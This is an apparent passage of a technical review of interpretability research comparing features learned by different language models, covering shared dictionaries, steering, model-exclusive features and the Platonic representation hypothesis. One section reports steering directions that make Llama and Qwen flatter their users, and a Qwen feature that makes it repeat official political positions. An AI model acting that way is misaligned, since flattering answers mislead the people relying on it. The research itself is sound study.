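| Programming operations | "readlines", "expand", "INSERT" | 0.67–0.77 |

The feature for positive appraisal is the best evidence for a shared abstract feature. It responded to both English and French test sentences, although the dictionary was trained on English text. The negative feature came up in searches for both moral wrongdoing and distress, so it seems more general than either concept.

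The conditional feature is probably less abstract than its label suggests, since it fires on "would" in most of the published examples. It has the highest correlation in the table, while features that many different words can trigger have lower ones. Six features are too few to establish a trend, and the programming feature may score low partly because the test text contained little code. Its 50 strongest activations in each model came from only eight or nine passages. Still, Wang and colleagues found the same order, and here it appears without any matching of separate dictionaries.

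The search can't show how often abstract features fail to recur. An entry counted only if it responded in all four models, and a family with no such entry may be missing from this dictionary rather than from the models.

### The same feature can do different things

Two models can detect the same thing and use the information differently. Ognev and colleagues scored each labelled feature on how well it detects its concept in the input and how well it promotes that concept in the output. Across pairs of models, the input scores had an average correlation of 0.52 and the output scores 0.48, so a feature's score in one model predicts only about a quarter of the variation in scores in another.

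A second test used descriptions written by a language model for 100 entries. The clarity of an entry's description in one model correlated at 0.93 with its clarity in another. For faithfulness, which measures whether changing the feature produces the behaviour described, the correlation was only 0.37. Both figures include many entries without a clear description. Only 10.6% of entry-model combinations received one, about the same share as for the best separate SAEs.

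The features also promote different words in different models. Ognev and colleagues added a feature's direction to the residual stream and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models was 19%, compared with zero for mismatched features. The true agreement is higher, because the comparison counts translations as different words. For example, a feature for geological layers promotes "sedimentary" in Gemma-3 and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen3.

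Adding a feature's direction in this way to change what a model writes is called steering. Ognev and colleagues steered all four models with 12 labelled features and had language models judge how often each feature's concept appeared in the continuations. At twice a feature's usual strong activation, this rate rose by 30 to 42 percentage points, though the text became less coherent. Steering with random features of the same size changed the rate by at most 4 points. The features for geological layers and for text in capitals worked in all four models, and those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three.

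Token-level detectors did not steer any model at any strength. Features for month names, large quantities and years in citations had no successes. Only two of the 12 features were lexical detectors, so the sample is very small, but the result is plausible. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a single-token feature from a late layer lowered its token's score by 0.18 to 0.26 on average. If the effect grows in proportion to strength, steering at four times the strength would raise the score by about 1 and make the word roughly three times as likely, but a rare word would still seldom appear in a 60-token continuation.

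For steering, then, the usual order is reversed, and the features that reliably change several models in the same direction are the broader ones.

### Late layers and middle layers

Ognev and colleagues repeated an early version of the experiment halfway through the models, at layer 14 of Qwen3, layer 8 of Llama-3.2 and OLMo-2, and layer 13 of Gemma-3. Reconstructing one model's vectors from another model's strengths explained 65.2% of the variance at this depth, versus 60.2% at 85% depth. At both depths, each model's reconstruction of its own vectors was about 94% as good as with separate SAEs.

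The middle layers therefore carry over somewhat better, which fits the geometric scores for the Pythia and Gemma dictionaries. This may be because late layers prepare the next token, and models with different tokenizers have different tokens to predict. But the cross-model figure also depends on how easily a layer's vectors can be reconstructed at all, and a five-point difference between two depths is weak evidence for a peak. The mid-depth results don't include correlations or feature types, and neither experiment covers an early layer.

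### Whether training imposes the sharing

Part of the agreement between the models is a product of training, because the loss rewards it. When Ognev and colleagues removed the term for cross-model reconstruction from an early version, the median correlation under joint selection fell from 0.874 to 0.698. Testing each model alone removes the forced co-activation, but only during the test. In half of the training steps, one model had selected entries for the other three, so its encoder had already learned to choose entries that suit them. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimizes both the choice of entries and the agreement of their strengths.

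An encoder is a set of linear detectors. Training can make detectors in two models respond to the same text as long as both models' vectors contain the necessary information, even if neither model's own dictionary would include such a feature. This matters most for single-word features, since SAEs find them even in models with random weights.

Ognev and colleagues attach new models to a dictionary that has already been trained. They freeze everything learned for the original models and train only an encoder, a decoder and their offsets for each new model.

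| New model | Variance explained, relative to its own SAE | Median correlation with the original models |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four in turn, with a dictionary trained on the other three (mean) | 97.9% | 0.785 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces attention in most layers with a cheaper variant | 97.2% | 0.784 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 100.6% | 0.786 |

The dictionary entries were fixed before the new model was added, so they can't be compromises fitted to it. This rules out one version of the objection but not the other, because the new encoder trains on the entries that the original models select and so learns to match their selections.

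In a more informative baseline from the same study, Ognev and colleagues fitted a linear map from the new model's vectors to Qwen3's, then applied Qwen3's encoder. The map was trained only to reproduce vectors, not to match features. The median correlation with the other original models was still 0.722 for Gemma-3 and 0.757 for Qwen3.5, although reconstruction fell to less than 70% of a separate SAE's figure. Most of the agreement in firing therefore arises without training for it. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) also aligns the models first, connecting several to a common space through linear adapters and then training one SAE in that space. Measured by the models' predictions, the shared SAE kept 93.8–98.8% of the benefit of separate SAEs.

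Ognev and colleagues tested SAEs that were trained separately and matched only afterward, so joint training can't have influenced the result. For each of ten categories of content, they took the five features in each model that best singled out the category and tested the matching features in the other models. The matching features kept 78% to 104% of the original features' precision, depending on the category. This is a modest standard, because the original features were fairly weak detectors, with an average precision of 0.15 to 0.43. Still, the result suggests that features for broad categories recur across models even when their activation correlations are low.

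For the entries that all four models use, RSA on the decoder directions was 0.31, compared with 0.00 for shuffled pairs. That is well above the late-layer scores for the two Gemma-2 models, possibly because the shared dictionary supplies the pairs, so there are no matching errors.

Attaching a model with random weights to the frozen dictionary would distinguish token-level features from abstract ones more clearly. If the single-word features carried over to that model and the features for appraisal or hedging did not, only the appraisal and hedging features would be evidence that training leads models to the same features.

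### Features that only one model has

The shared dictionary contains almost no exclusive features. Ognev and colleagues checked the encoders' responses without any selection step and found 24 entries, 0.07% of the dictionary, that respond in just one model, 21 of them in Gemma-3. This count is weak evidence of how many exclusive features the models have, because a shared entry reduces the error for four models and an exclusive entry reduces it for only one.

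Jiralerspong and Bricken demonstrated this bias with artificial data whose true features they knew. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive features later than the shared ones. They therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. The crosscoder rebuilds model A's vectors from A's own entries and the shared ones, and it doesn't use A's entries for model B. In their main experiments, they reserved 5% of the 131,072 entries for each model, so they chose the proportion of exclusive features in advance.

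The middle layers of Qwen3-8B yielded a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yielded one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Qwen feature made the model repeat official positions, and weakening it led to franker answers about events such as the Tiananmen Square protests. To test whether each feature was exclusive to its model, its direction was transferred to the other model with a separately fitted affine map, and it had almost no effect there.

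They repeated the search with GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, and found a GPT-OSS feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. This pair is larger than the models in the comparisons that count shared features, which stop at roughly 9 billion parameters, but the search finds differences between the models and doesn't measure how much they share.

All of these exclusive features are abstract, but this doesn't show that abstract features are more often exclusive, because Jiralerspong and Bricken screened for features related to potentially harmful behaviour, which would exclude a feature for a comma. Most of the entries in the reserved parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied with the random seed. The feature for Communist Party positions appeared in all three runs of the main setup, but the one for American exceptionalism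 appeared in only two.

Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that calling a feature exclusive to one model is also a claim about representation. Llama can contain information about the Chinese government's positions without having a single direction that makes its outputs adopt them.

Other abstract features did carry over between the same two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, found the ten shared features closest to it, and combined those features' directions in Qwen. The combined direction made Qwen flatter users in a very similar way. No single feature in the dictionary was close to the original direction (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so two models can share an abstract trait even when no single feature in the shared dictionary represents it.

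## Model scale: tests of the Platonic representation hypothesis

The four models that share Ognev and colleagues' dictionary all have between one and two billion parameters, so their agreement doesn't show whether larger models have more in common. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known prediction that larger models do. They argue that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different kinds of input, such as text and images, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and sentences correspond to the shadows, and events in the world to the things that cast them.

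Most tests of the hypothesis measure how similarly a language model and an image model represent the same material. They include models of up to about 70 billion parameters, far larger than those in the dictionary studies, but they compare whole vectors instead of features.

### Why larger models might converge

Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because few representations are good for many tasks at once, so training a model on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work. Model size should also increase convergence. If a best representation exists, two large models can both come close to it, while two small ones may settle on different approximations. Large models could still fit the same data in different, complicated ways, but training tends to favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger models.

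They also prove a version of the claim for an idealized world in which every image or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. The models in the proof learn to recognise which observations occur close together in time. The best such model gives observations $a$ and $b$ vectors whose inner product is

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

Here $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur together, and $c$ is a constant. The probabilities depend only on the events, so a model of images and a model of text arrive at the same inner products, apart from the constant. The constant cancels in the distances between vectors:

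$$\lVert f(a)-f(b)\rVert^2 = \langle f(a),f(a)\rangle + \langle f(b),f(b)\rangle - 2\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle$$

Every distance between vectors is therefore the same in both models, so one model's vectors are a rotated or mirrored copy of the other's, possibly shifted. A dictionary trained on one model would work in the other after the same transformation. The full hypothesis thus implies shared features, at least for models that have reached the endpoint.

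Real captions leave out most of what an image contains, and some sentences have no obvious image. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information two kinds of input share limits how similar the models can become.

### Nearest-neighbour overlap

For their main experiment, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. An image model processed the images and a language model processed the captions. For every item $i$, they found the $k=10$ items with the most similar vectors in each model, $S_A(i)$ and $S_B(i)$, and calculated the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

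$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

They did this for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families.

Agreement between a language model's neighbours and those of the image models rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted web text. In a separate comparison of 78 image models, those that did well on more of the 19 test tasks were more similar to one another.

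The highest overlap between a language model and an image model was only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Two unrelated models, each picking ten neighbours from 1,023 candidates, would share about 0.1 by chance, a score of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

Neighbour overlap measures how models arrange inputs, not which dictionary features they have. Suppose two models each have features for praise, complaint, hotels and restaurants, and all four fire on exactly the same reviews in both. In model A, the features for hotels and restaurants fire with strength 2 and those for praise and complaint with strength 1, while in model B the strengths are the other way round. If the feature directions are perpendicular and of length 1, the distances from a review that praises a hotel are:

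| Distance to | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint about a hotel | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Praise for a restaurant | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| A complaint about a restaurant | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The nearest neighbour is the hotel complaint in model A and the restaurant praise in model B. At $k=1$ the overlap is zero for all four kinds of review, although every feature has a counterpart in the other model with an activation correlation of 1.

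The measure also largely misses token-level features. Huh and colleagues averaged a language model's vectors over all the tokens of a caption, so a feature that fires on one token out of 20 contributes a twentieth of its strength. A feature for the caption's topic can fire on many tokens and contribute much more. They found no strong signal when they used only the last token's vector.

### Correcting for chance

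The hypothesis drew several challenges in 2026. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger models can look more similar purely by chance. One measure they examined is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities between items at once:

$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\langle \bar K_A, \bar K_B\rangle}{\lVert\bar K_A\rVert\,\lVert\bar K_B\rVert}$$

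The matrix $\bar K_A$ contains the inner products of model A's vectors for every pair of items, after centering. CKA is a global measure because it counts pairs of unrelated items as well as close neighbours.

With a limited number of items, even unrelated vectors have a CKA above zero, and this baseline grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Larger models usually have vectors with more dimensions, so their CKA scores rise even if nothing else changes. The baseline for neighbour overlap doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

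To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, so that images no longer had their own captions, and computed the score again. After many shuffles, they took the value $\tau$ that about 5% of the scores exceed and rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\Big)$$

A score no better than chance becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. Because the original study reported the highest score over all pairs of layers, the highest score was also taken in every shuffle.

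They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image models, using the same 1,024 items. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and that of Procrustes distance, another global measure, fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging only on which items are close neighbours, not on how far apart those neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Global convergence became much weaker in their results but did not disappear, since a correlation of 0.45 is still a positive trend.

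### The best of many layer pairs

Taking the highest score over all pairs of layers favours deep models, because more comparisons give chance more opportunities. If $n$ scores are independent noise with a bell-shaped distribution, the largest is on average no more than about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above their mean:

| Models | Pairs of layers | $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | 6 × 12 = 72 | 2.9 |
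| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 26 × 42 = 1,092 | 3.7 |

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 could by itself raise the highest score by up to about 0.06 for the Pythia models and 0.07 for the Gemma models. The average increases are somewhat smaller, about 2.4 and 3.3 standard deviations. Because neighbouring layers resemble each other, there are also fewer independent comparisons than layer pairs.

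The effect is tiny for neighbour overlap. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, the standard deviation under random pairing is about 0.001, so even 3.7 standard deviations is only about 0.004, compared with a score of 0.16.

CKA has a more serious problem, because its baseline differs from layer to layer. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that this can make the correction itself remove a real trend. When the items are randomly paired, the average CKA of two layers is

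$$\frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_A\,\text{PR}_B}}{n-1}$$

where $n$ is now the number of items. $\text{PR}$ is the participation ratio, roughly the number of dimensions along which a layer's vectors vary. If both layers have a participation ratio of 100, the baseline for 1,024 items is about 0.10. If it is 400 for the language model's layer, the baseline is about 0.20.

The threshold $\tau$ for the highest score tends to follow the layer with the highest baseline, which may not be the layer that produced the highest score. Suppose a small language model reaches a CKA of 0.40 and all its layers have a baseline of 0.10. A larger one reaches 0.44 at a layer with the same baseline, but its last layer has a baseline of 0.20. The corrected scores are

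$$\frac{0.40-0.10}{1-0.10}\approx 0.33 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.44-0.20}{1-0.20} = 0.30$$

The larger model now appears less similar to the image model. If its score had been corrected with the baseline for the layer that produced it, the result would have been 0.38, and the trend would have remained.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The trends in the table are rank correlations between model size and CKA, averaged over image models.

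| Family | Parameters | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest baseline grew at least as fast as the score. In Pythia, the score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size and the threshold by only 0.0063, so the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers chosen in advance, either halfway through or at the end, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families.

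These results reopen the question of global convergence but do not settle it. Three sizes of LLaMA-1 and three of OpenLLaMA are too few for a statistically significant trend, and depth and width both increase with model size. Correcting each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum also did not restore the LLaMA-1 trend. The trend was −0.88, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that it would keep its sign.

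The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Like Huh and colleagues, Shi and colleagues normally cap extreme values. With capping, the trend halfway through the BLOOMZ models was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When they only scaled the vectors to equal length, the trends reversed to −1.00 and −0.92. The massive activations that make SAE features unreliable may therefore also affect tests of the hypothesis, including the neighbour result that held after correction for chance.

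### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in scale and in the information they use. Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are related, while CKA also depends on how similar they are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two differences.

Minimum spanning trees provide a global counterpart to neighbour overlap. A model's tree is the set of links that connects all items with the smallest total length, and two models score well if their trees contain the same links, whatever the lengths. On the same 204 model pairs and with the correction for chance, tree overlap generally rose with model capability, and its correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

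They then required the models to agree on distances as well. Each neighbour or link that two models share received the weight

$$w = \exp\Big(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{t}\Big)$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the distances in the two models, divided by a typical large distance in each. A smaller $t$ is stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $t=1$, 0.39 at $t=0.1$ and almost zero at $t=0.01$.

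Average scores fell at nearly the same rate for neighbours and trees. At $t=0.1$, neighbour scores were 39% of their original values and tree scores were 35%. At $t=0.01$, both were about 6%. The rise in scores with capability also flattened. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

Shi and colleagues point out a weakness in the global part of this conclusion. If no two distances are equal, the minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Such links made up about 88% of those that two models' trees shared, so tree overlap is mostly nearest-neighbour overlap. The remaining links agreed more often than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

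### From a thousand captions to fifteen million

A set of 1,024 items is so sparse that two models may have the same nearest neighbour for an item because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a car. In a small set, its nearest neighbour may be the only similar car. In a large set, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for the image model and a caption naming the same make for the language model.

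Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison for the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, using up to 15 million candidate neighbours. As the candidate set grew, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and that of the single nearest neighbour from 0.058 to 0.001. When they instead compared the nearest 1% of the set, the overlap stayed about the same. The two models' representations therefore share broad categories but hardly any of the finer order within them.

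The link with capability also depends on how many neighbours are compared. With a million items, better language models no longer shared more of each item's ten nearest neighbours with the image model, but the trend returned when the comparison used 10,000 neighbours, or 1% of the set. The ten neighbours in the original experiment were also about 1% of its set, so the original trend concerns coarse agreement.

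Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continued in newer language models, using 55 models and the original 1,024 items. When capability was measured by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer ones less accurately than the newer models' own average would have ($R^2$ between −1.75 and −0.58). The trend partly held when capability was measured by the language-prediction tests HellaSwag and Wikitext ($R^2$ of 0.30 and 0.49).

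Shi and colleagues attribute the drop in large sets at least partly to the finer scale of comparison, because an item's fixed number of nearest neighbours lie closer to it as the set grows. Koepke and colleagues describe the same mechanism, so the disagreement is mainly about whether coarse agreement counts as convergence. Larger sets do not always reduce overlap, however. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of captioned images from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between language and image models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the median overlap between Pythia-410M models with different seeds hardly changed.

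For language models, comparisons with one another matter more than comparisons with image models. Two language models that each share two of ten neighbours with an image model may share none with each other. In practice, language models share many neighbours. OpenLLaMA's 3- and 13-billion-parameter models were among the same-modality pairs whose overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 even in the large sets. Six language models also ordered long image descriptions within a category almost identically, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98 across families.

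These results show substantial agreement between language models, but they don't show whether agreement increases with model size. The RSA scores are far higher than the roughly 0.2 for decoder directions because the scores compare vectors for whole descriptions. Two models can arrange descriptions similarly even if their dictionaries arrange features differently.

### Dictionary features at different model sizes

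The dictionary studies don't include a series of model sizes that would test the hypothesis. The Pythia and Gemma-2 pairs differ in model family, training text and tokenizer as well as size. The public Pythia dictionaries limit the number of active features per token, while those for Gemma-2 learn a threshold for each feature. The Pythia comparison runs from the first layer to the last, while the Gemma-2 comparisons sample layers unevenly.

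These differences are large enough to hide an effect of model size or create the appearance of one. The Gemma-2 pair's higher SVCCA is therefore not evidence that larger models share more features, since it exceeds even the average score between two dictionaries for the same model, Pythia-70m.

Most comparisons also pair a small model with a larger one, while the hypothesis predicts that two large models resemble each other more than two small ones do. In a mixed pair, the result depends on which model's features are matched against the other's. Suppose a small model has 100 features and a larger one has the same 100 plus another 100 of its own. Every feature of the small model has a match, but only half of the larger model's features do. If Chen and colleagues are right that larger models spend their extra dimensions on more specific meanings, the average match for a large model's dictionary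 could fall even though the dictionary has lost no features.

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison of sizes is Wang and colleagues' repetition of their experiment with models of 2.8 billion parameters. Dividing their average best-match correlations by the score for two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model gives a rough correction for the dictionaries:

| Comparison | About 0.15 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
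|---|---|---|
| Pythia features matched in Mamba | 84% | 90% |
| Features matched between two Pythia models | 90% | 96% |

Both figures rise by about six percentage points, so agreement between the larger models is closer to the limit that the dictionaries set. This is modest support for convergence, because it comes from only two model sizes and the seed control for the larger one is imperfect. If the larger models' dictionaries did not grow with the models, they may have captured mainly the more frequent features. The only result on feature complexity is for the small models, so the rise could come from token-level features, abstract ones or both.

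The counts of universal neurons in GPT-2 small and medium are evidence against the hypothesis that larger models converge more, but they may only reflect how models distribute features over neurons.

A proper series would compare two models trained from different seeds at each of several sizes within one family. Each model would need two SAEs trained with the same recipe, and some dictionaries should stay a fixed size while others grow with the model. The features would also need complexity ratings, because a different mix of features could change the average match even if each type recurred equally often at every size.

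### How features change during training

Dictionaries provide clearer evidence on how features change within one model as it learns. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on middle-layer outputs from checkpoints (saved versions) of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about one billion parameters each.

The checkpoints were chosen around sudden changes in the model. Pythia's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, so one of the crosscoders covered the checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

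To see when a feature matters, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much switching it off would change the model's preference for the correct verb form. If $E_c$ is this effect at checkpoint $c$, the feature's relative effect is

$$\frac{|E_c|}{|E_1|+|E_2|+|E_3|}$$

They described the ten most influential features at each checkpoint by reading the texts on which those features fired most strongly. The table shows some of their Pythia examples.

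| What the feature fires on | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word part "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The first and third rows suggest how a broader feature can replace a token-level one. The ending "-ists" identifies some plural subjects, such as "scientists", while a feature that detects plural nouns for people covers many more with different endings. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that more general features gradually replace those for particular tokens and languages.

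The feature for "woman" loses influence and then regains some of it, so the change is not steady. A feature with only a small effect on verb agreement hasn't necessarily disappeared. The final model may still detect "-ists" and use it for something else. The features in the table come from one training run and one grammatical task, so they don't show how the whole dictionary changed.

All three checkpoints are the same size, so the shift towards general features is an effect of training time. Larger models might make this shift sooner or take it further, but comparing their final dictionaries could show this only if the models had trained on the same amount of text.
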